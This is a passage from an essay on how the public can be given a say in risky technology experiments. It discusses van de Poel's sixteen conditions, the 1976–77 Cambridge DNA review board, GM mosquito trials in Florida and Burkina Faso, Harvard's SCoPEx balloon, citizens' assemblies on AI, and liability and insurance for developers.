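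The third argument is that one company's restraint would change little, because a less careful competitor would take its place. This is the unilateralist's curse from the point of view of a company that expects somebody else to go ahead. Häggström accepts that this belief helps explain how AI companies behave, but he compares acting on it to overusing a common pasture because the neighbours will do the same. Each company's choice may make sense on its own, but together the choices can produce a result that no company wants. The argument is much weaker against a rule that would also bind competitors.

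Khlaaf and Myers West object to a version of this argument in which the competitor is China. They point out that Starr wanted society to make the decision even during a real nuclear arms race, and considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts made it themselves. They argue that if American companies set the limits to keep democracies ahead, the companies are adopting the autocratic habits they say they are competing against.

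They reach this conclusion without sharing Häggström's fears. They consider talk of existential risk speculative and think it distracts from the failures of existing systems, especially in the armed forces. They propose holding AI in military and other safety-critical systems to the standards those systems already have to meet. This would be a practical way to limit the risk from an AI system that helps choose targets or run a power station, because engineers can say what the system is for and what counts as a failure. Such standards are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

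Raman and colleagues propose that companies, governments, academics and civil society groups should set thresholds together. They also want the thresholds to cover harms such as large-scale discrimination and misinformation, as well as the weapons and cyberattacks that dominate company policies. A wider group might notice harms that developers overlook. Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already identified.

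Outsiders would face the same shortage of evidence as the companies. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters may give only a very broad range. If a regulator set a limit of one in a million and the estimates for a model ran from one in a billion to one in fifty, the limit alone wouldn't settle whether to release it. The researchers therefore recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, and would rather have "good, not perfect" ones soon than wait for better data. With such a margin, uncertainty about a model would count against releasing it, whereas a company deciding for itself can treat the same uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

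## How can the people at risk be given a say, and has it worked?

If no single person may veto a technology, the people it endangers need some other protection. Van de Poel tries to provide it with sixteen conditions for responsible experiments. To write them, he sorted the requirements of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy, and justice. He then adapted the requirements to technologies whose developers can't identify everyone at risk and may not know what the risks are.

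### Sixteen conditions

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits remains.<br>2. Someone monitors the data and the risks, and protects people's privacy.<br>3. The organisers can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to.<br>4. They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can.<br>5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.<br>6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid locking society into the technology.<br>7. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
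| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.<br>9. It is clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The people exposed know about the experiment.<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.<br>12. The people exposed can influence how it is set up, run, monitored, evaluated, changed and stopped.<br>13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit.<br>15. The hazards and benefits fall fairly.<br>16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

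The conditions on harm reflect van de Poel's preference for small steps. A city that scrapped its buses when driverless taxis arrived would lose some of its resilience, or ability to cope with surprises. Condition 8 is easier to meet than the rule for medical trials, which requires weighing benefits against risks. Van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can calculate that balance for a technology with unknown effects. He includes condition 9 because these experiments often have no single experimenter. In Tempe, for example, Arizona left safety to Uber, which left emergency braking to its operator.

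Van de Poel's conditions 10 to 13 take the place of individual consent. An experiment can go ahead without everyone's agreement, but people must be told about it, which at least lets them try to avoid it, object to it or report harm. A democratically legitimate body must also approve the experiment. Van de Poel doesn't list which bodies qualify, but an elected council clearly would, unlike a panel chosen by the developer.

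He worries that a majority could sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, and several other conditions are meant to prevent this. The people exposed must have influence from the design of the experiment to the decision to stop it, which partly answers Hansson's complaint that consent comes too late. One group may not bear all the danger and get nothing in return. Anyone who suffers harm that can't be undone must receive compensation.

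Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. A customer can delete an app, but a resident below a rocket's path can withdraw only by moving away or making the company stop. If she has a right to make it stop, she has the veto that van de Poel wanted to avoid. He handles such conflicts by treating all sixteen conditions as prima facie obligations, which bind unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. If the danger of flooding were great enough, for example, a town could build a flood barrier that no resident can opt out of. He offers the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and expects people to revise them with experience.

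He doesn't say who decides when a reason is strong enough to override a condition, so a developer that judged its own case could set aside any condition it found inconvenient. Approval can also come too late to change much. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 article on dangerous biological research, defends democratic decisions about risks to people who can't consent. But it argues that giving local people seats on a review committee is not nearly enough, because the choice of what research to fund comes long before the committee meets.

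### Lay residents review DNA research in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which American microbiologists had paused two years earlier. It would have P3 containment, the second-highest of four levels, with air locks and restricted access. The history *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes modestly publicised and sparsely attended meetings about the plan. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could threaten the whole world. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked whether the work would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most crowded cities in the country. Activists warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

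The Cambridge city council held two packed hearings and then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium eventually lasted about six months. The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents "from different walks of life" as its members and explained why in a letter kept with the city's records (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and most of them already had a fixed view.

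The eight voting members included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The chairman, who was also the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months, from federal officials and famous scientists but also from laboratory technicians and critics. The board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees, but its role was limited to giving advice on public health.

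In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than the federal ones, with monitoring for escaped organisms and a permanent city committee to oversee the work. It wrote that knowledge could not justify a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

The council made the recommendations law the following month. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban and, when that failed, joined a unanimous vote for the board's rules. Another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, thought a ban would be useless because scientists would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. The new law prohibited work that needed the highest level of containment. The National Library of Medicine notes that it also required university safety committees to include laboratory technicians,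 who are among the people most exposed.

Cambridge largely met van de Poel's conditions. Residents heard about the research before the laboratory opened, an elected council approved it, and a permanent committee gave the city continuing influence. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reports that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. But the rules hindered some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel-winning virologist at MIT, complained that they stopped him from doing work that federal guidelines allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

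The city's control weakened once public attention faded. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the rules, and by the following year the oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce them. The rules returned because Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, wanted to open a laboratory near Harvard and MIT in 1980 and preferred Cambridge's strict but settled rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste and help pay for inspections and health monitoring. But it resisted yearly permit reviews, which could have closed the laboratory after it had spent millions, and the city accepted a yearly inspection instead. A former member of the review board told a hearing that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very, very frightened". The council approved the revised rules 8–1 in 1981, as The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*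 reports.

The committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in the city, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis there or anywhere else. That may be because the board's precautions worked or because the research was safer than people feared. The companies' arrival is evidence that lay oversight need not drive an industry away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's law, the most restrictive of its kind in the country, created conditions that helped anchor the industry there. A town without Harvard and MIT might not get the same result.

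### Two votes in the Florida Keys

Cambridge had one council that could speak for the whole city, but in Monroe County, Florida, the county and the neighbourhood chosen for a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes gave opposite answers on the same day. Oxitec, a British company, had modified male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, the species that spreads dengue and Zika, so that their offspring would die. The local mosquito control district became interested after a dengue outbreak in Key West in 2009 and 2010. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified “Sterile” Mosquitoes, Key West* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) found that only half of the community knew about the plan, despite outreach and media coverage, and only half of those people supported it.

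By 2016 the proposed site was Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. Seawater and a highway isolated its mosquitoes from others, which would make the effect of a release easier to measure. But this isolation also meant that a small group of people would be exposed first.

On 8 November 2016, Key Haven voted 419 to 224 against the trial, while the county voted 23,218 to 16,912 in favour, according to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. Neither vote was binding. The mosquito control board would decide, and three of its five seats were up for election the same day (WLRN, 2016). The board's chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, but he expected the board to find another site, according to KFF Health News. The board then voted three to two to approve a contract with Oxitec, according to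 Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*.

Oxitec later switched to a newer strain of mosquito, and federal regulators approved a trial in 2020. Releases began in 2021 on three other islands in the Keys, without another referendum. Key Haven's refusal had therefore kept the trial away, even though it had no legal force. Residents of the three islands could vote in 2016, but only on a general question about an older strain, and they never had a separate vote on releases beside their homes. An elected board had approved the trial, as van de Poel's condition 11 requires, but the people most exposed still had less say than the residents of Key Haven.

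### A village agreement in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, an international research project funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, asked for a whole village's agreement before releasing mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. The project hopes eventually to use gene drives, genetic changes that pass to nearly all offspring instead of about half and so can spread through a wild population. But its first release, in the village of Bana in July 2019, used several thousand sterile males that had no gene drive and could not start a lasting population.

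The researchers spent years holding meetings and visiting households in Bana, and worked with linguists to explain genetics in Dioula, a local language. The national biosafety agency approved the release in 2018, and the village agreed to it collectively. The researchers sought individual consent only from people who took part directly, such as by letting a team collect mosquitoes in their homes.

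Critics doubted that this agreement meant much. ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, released a film in 2018 in which people from nearby villages said nobody had consulted them. The African Centre for Biodiversity objected that Bana would bear a risk for no direct benefit, since the release was not meant to reduce malaria. Target Malaria said openly that the release was meant to collect data and gain experience. The villagers might benefit if a later version worked, but so would millions of people who had not hosted a trial. Target Malaria also ran the consultation itself, so residents learned about the mosquitoes largely from people who wanted to release them.

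In August 2025 the project released another strain without a gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan. It had official approval, but the government suspended the work within days, then ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country and ordered the destruction of its modified mosquitoes. Burkinabè campaign groups had been calling for a halt. Target Malaria said it had followed the country's laws.

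The villages' agreement gave them no power over this decision either. Soldiers had seized control of the country in 2022, so neither the approval of the second release nor the order to stop came from an elected government. Steel's argument that researchers usually get the community's permission by obeying the law is weak under an unelected government. A village's own agreement matters more there, but the people of Souroukoudingan could not keep the project going, just as people in the next village could not have stopped it.

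### Harvard's geoengineering balloon

Harvard researchers faced opposition before they had flown anything. Their Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have sent a balloon up about 20 kilometres to release up to two kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust, far too little to affect the climate. Instruments on the balloon would have measured how the particles behaved and reflected sunlight. The team first wanted to test the balloon without releasing particles, and arranged a flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021.

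Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019 to review the project's safety and its dealings with the public. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami organisations in Finland, Norway, Sweden and Russia, joined three Swedish environmental groups in writing to the committee, asking for the flight to be cancelled. They objected that Harvard had planned a flight in Sweden without first talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish researchers, and that the committee was almost entirely American. Above all, they feared that research on cooling the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions and could lead to a technology with catastrophic effects.

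The Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, withdrew the following month. The advisory committee recommended waiting until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended.

A balloon carrying only instruments posed little danger to anyone in Kiruna, and van de Poel's conditions on containment and small steps would have been easy to meet. The objectors cared more about condition 6, since a small experiment may build support for a larger one. On that view, the people with a stake in the flight included many more than those living beneath it. Some were people in hot countries who might want the research to continue, and nobody asked them before the project stopped. The Saami Council had no formal veto, but it did not need one because the launch company would not proceed without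 public support.

This outcome could also discourage openness. SCoPEx, which had a public plan and a committee that critics could write to, never released a particle, while Make Sunsets consulted nobody and kept launching its balloons. If only careful researchers have to consult people, the field may be left to those who don't, so any duty to consult needs to apply to everyone who wants to launch.

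### Who counts, and who writes the question

Florida's two votes show how much the result depends on which residents organisers ask. Key Haven voted against the trial, the county voted for it, and people in Miami, where Zika was already spreading, had no vote. Steel raised the same problem about the French antibiotic trial. One solution is to let the county decide whether to hold a trial and each neighbourhood decide whether to host it. This works if there are several possible sites, but not if the technology would affect everyone wherever it is used.

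In a single county-wide vote, Key Haven would have been outvoted. The majority for the trial in the county was 6,306, while the majority against it in Key Haven was 195. Under Varelius's weighted voting, each Key Haven vote would have had to count more than 30 times as much as a vote elsewhere to change the result. That weight, or any other, would be hard to defend to the losing voters. Letting the neighbourhood decline to be the site avoids the need to choose a weight.

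The sponsor of a trial often decides what people are asked about it. Key Haven's ballot asked about a trial "to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases", according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016). The wording mentioned the hoped-for benefit but no possible harm, and voters could not choose another way of controlling mosquitoes. *Public engagement pathways for emerging GM insect technologies* describes a similar limit in consultations by the European Food Safety Authority, which invites comments on technical assessments but treats the values behind them as out of scope. A resident could correct a figure for how far mosquitoes fly, but could not object that she would rather live with more mosquitoes than take part in an experiment.

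The Cambridge board's question was also narrow, since it could consider only public health. The board said in its report that genetic research raised "profound philosophical issues" beyond its remit. Park and Thacher, who wrote for a radical science magazine, regretted that it had not asked who would profit from genetic engineering or what it would be used for. But the narrow question also helped eight people with no training in the field reach a unanimous answer within months, whereas an open-ended inquiry into the future of genetics might not have finished before the moratorium ended.

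Lay members must get their facts from experts, which is less of a problem if the experts disagree in front of them. Park and Thacher thought the Cambridge board could resist pressure from Harvard and MIT partly because other scientists and technicians were there to challenge the universities. Board members could do their job without becoming biologists, by judging which witnesses were credible, what those witnesses stood to gain, and whether their claims rested on data, as politicians do when scientists advise them. Sheldon Krimsky, a member, said the board noticed that many assurances of safety relied on analogy and theory instead of experiments. Cambridge also had a dissenting Nobel laureate, Wald, and few villages or small towns have someone like that nearby. Elsewhere, the organisers would need to pay for independent experts and let the residents choose some of them.

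The people consulted also need to know what their answer can change. International guidelines for medical research, which Steel quotes, advise researchers and communities to agree in advance on "who will have the final say". Key Haven's residents at least knew that their vote was advisory. In Bana, agreement was a condition of the release, but it did not protect the project from the national government six years later.

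### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random, usually with adjustments so that they resemble the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence for several days and make recommendations. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to fill the assembly with supporters, though the organisers still choose the question and most of the speakers.

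Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, when 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and gave the government recommendations for European policy. AI companies have run similar exercises. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain to discuss how chatbots should behave. The same year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and later adopted one of them, on respect for people with disabilities, for its commercial models.

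No developer had to follow the results of these exercises. Anthropic adopted one principle and was free to ignore the others. The exercises mostly covered general policy or how a chatbot should behave, and participants did not decide whether a company could release a model or how much risk it could impose on everyone else. The companies may have learned something useful, but van de Poel's condition 12 requires influence over stopping an experiment as well as over its details.

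An assembly can affect policy if a government promises to act on its advice. Ireland's parliament put abortion to a referendum in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution, and two-thirds of voters approved the change. A government could similarly ask an assembly to recommend a maximum risk for AI releases and promise to hold a parliamentary vote on the recommendation. A town has less leverage over AI. Cambridge could regulate Harvard's laboratory in 1977 because the laboratory was in the city. The city held a public meeting about AI in 2025, according to Cambridge Day, but most of the AI systems its residents are exposed to come from companies based elsewhere.

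### Making developers pay for the risk

Liability protects people even if nobody consulted them, because a developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The developer also doesn't need to know beforehand who those people are. Uber never asked for Elaine Herzberg's consent, but it reached a settlement with members of her family within two weeks of her death.

Developers will be careful enough only if they can pay for the worst that could happen. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets plans a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It would rationally refuse to spend $5 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent $10 million in expected damage.

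Compulsory insurance can close this gap. If the company had to insure itself for the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be at least $10 million, and an insurer would charge less if the company took the precaution. The insurer would also have its own money at stake, so it would have a better reason than an enthusiast to examine the developer's safety claims. The victims could collect even if the company went bankrupt. A British law of 2018 makes insurers pay people injured by a car that was driving itself and lets the insurers recover the money afterwards from whoever was responsible, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait while the manufacturer and the insurer argue about the software.

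But legislators often limit the cover. American launch companies must insure against claims from the public, but never for more than $500 million per launch, and the government may pay some of the claims above that. The United States has also capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957. The cap is now about $16 billion per accident, which the operators would pay through insurance and a shared fund. Both arrangements guarantee victims some money, but they also shift part of the largest risks back to the public. Congress set these limits because it feared that companies would not build reactors or launch rockets if they had to cover the worst case.

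Nobody, including insurers, could pay for an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and there might be no court left to award damages. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts should impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened. Weil would also require them to carry insurance. His proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on courts being able to estimate how close each one came to disaster. The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 to make it easier for people to claim damages for harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

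People who are given a say may ask for insurance. Steel describes an HIV prevention trial planned in Cambodia in the early 2000s. A sex workers' union pressed demands on behalf of its members, including insurance for participants after the trial. The American agency funding the research could not commit money for that period, public meetings failed to resolve the dispute, and the Cambodian authorities cancelled the trial.

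But neither damages nor insurance lets people shape a trial before it starts. A person harmed by a new technology must usually show what caused the injury, which is easier after a car crash than after a slow change in an ecosystem. Money also can't compensate someone who has died. If the Key Haven trial had gone ahead and injured someone, that person could have sued, but the 419 residents who voted against the trial wanted it held elsewhere or not at all.
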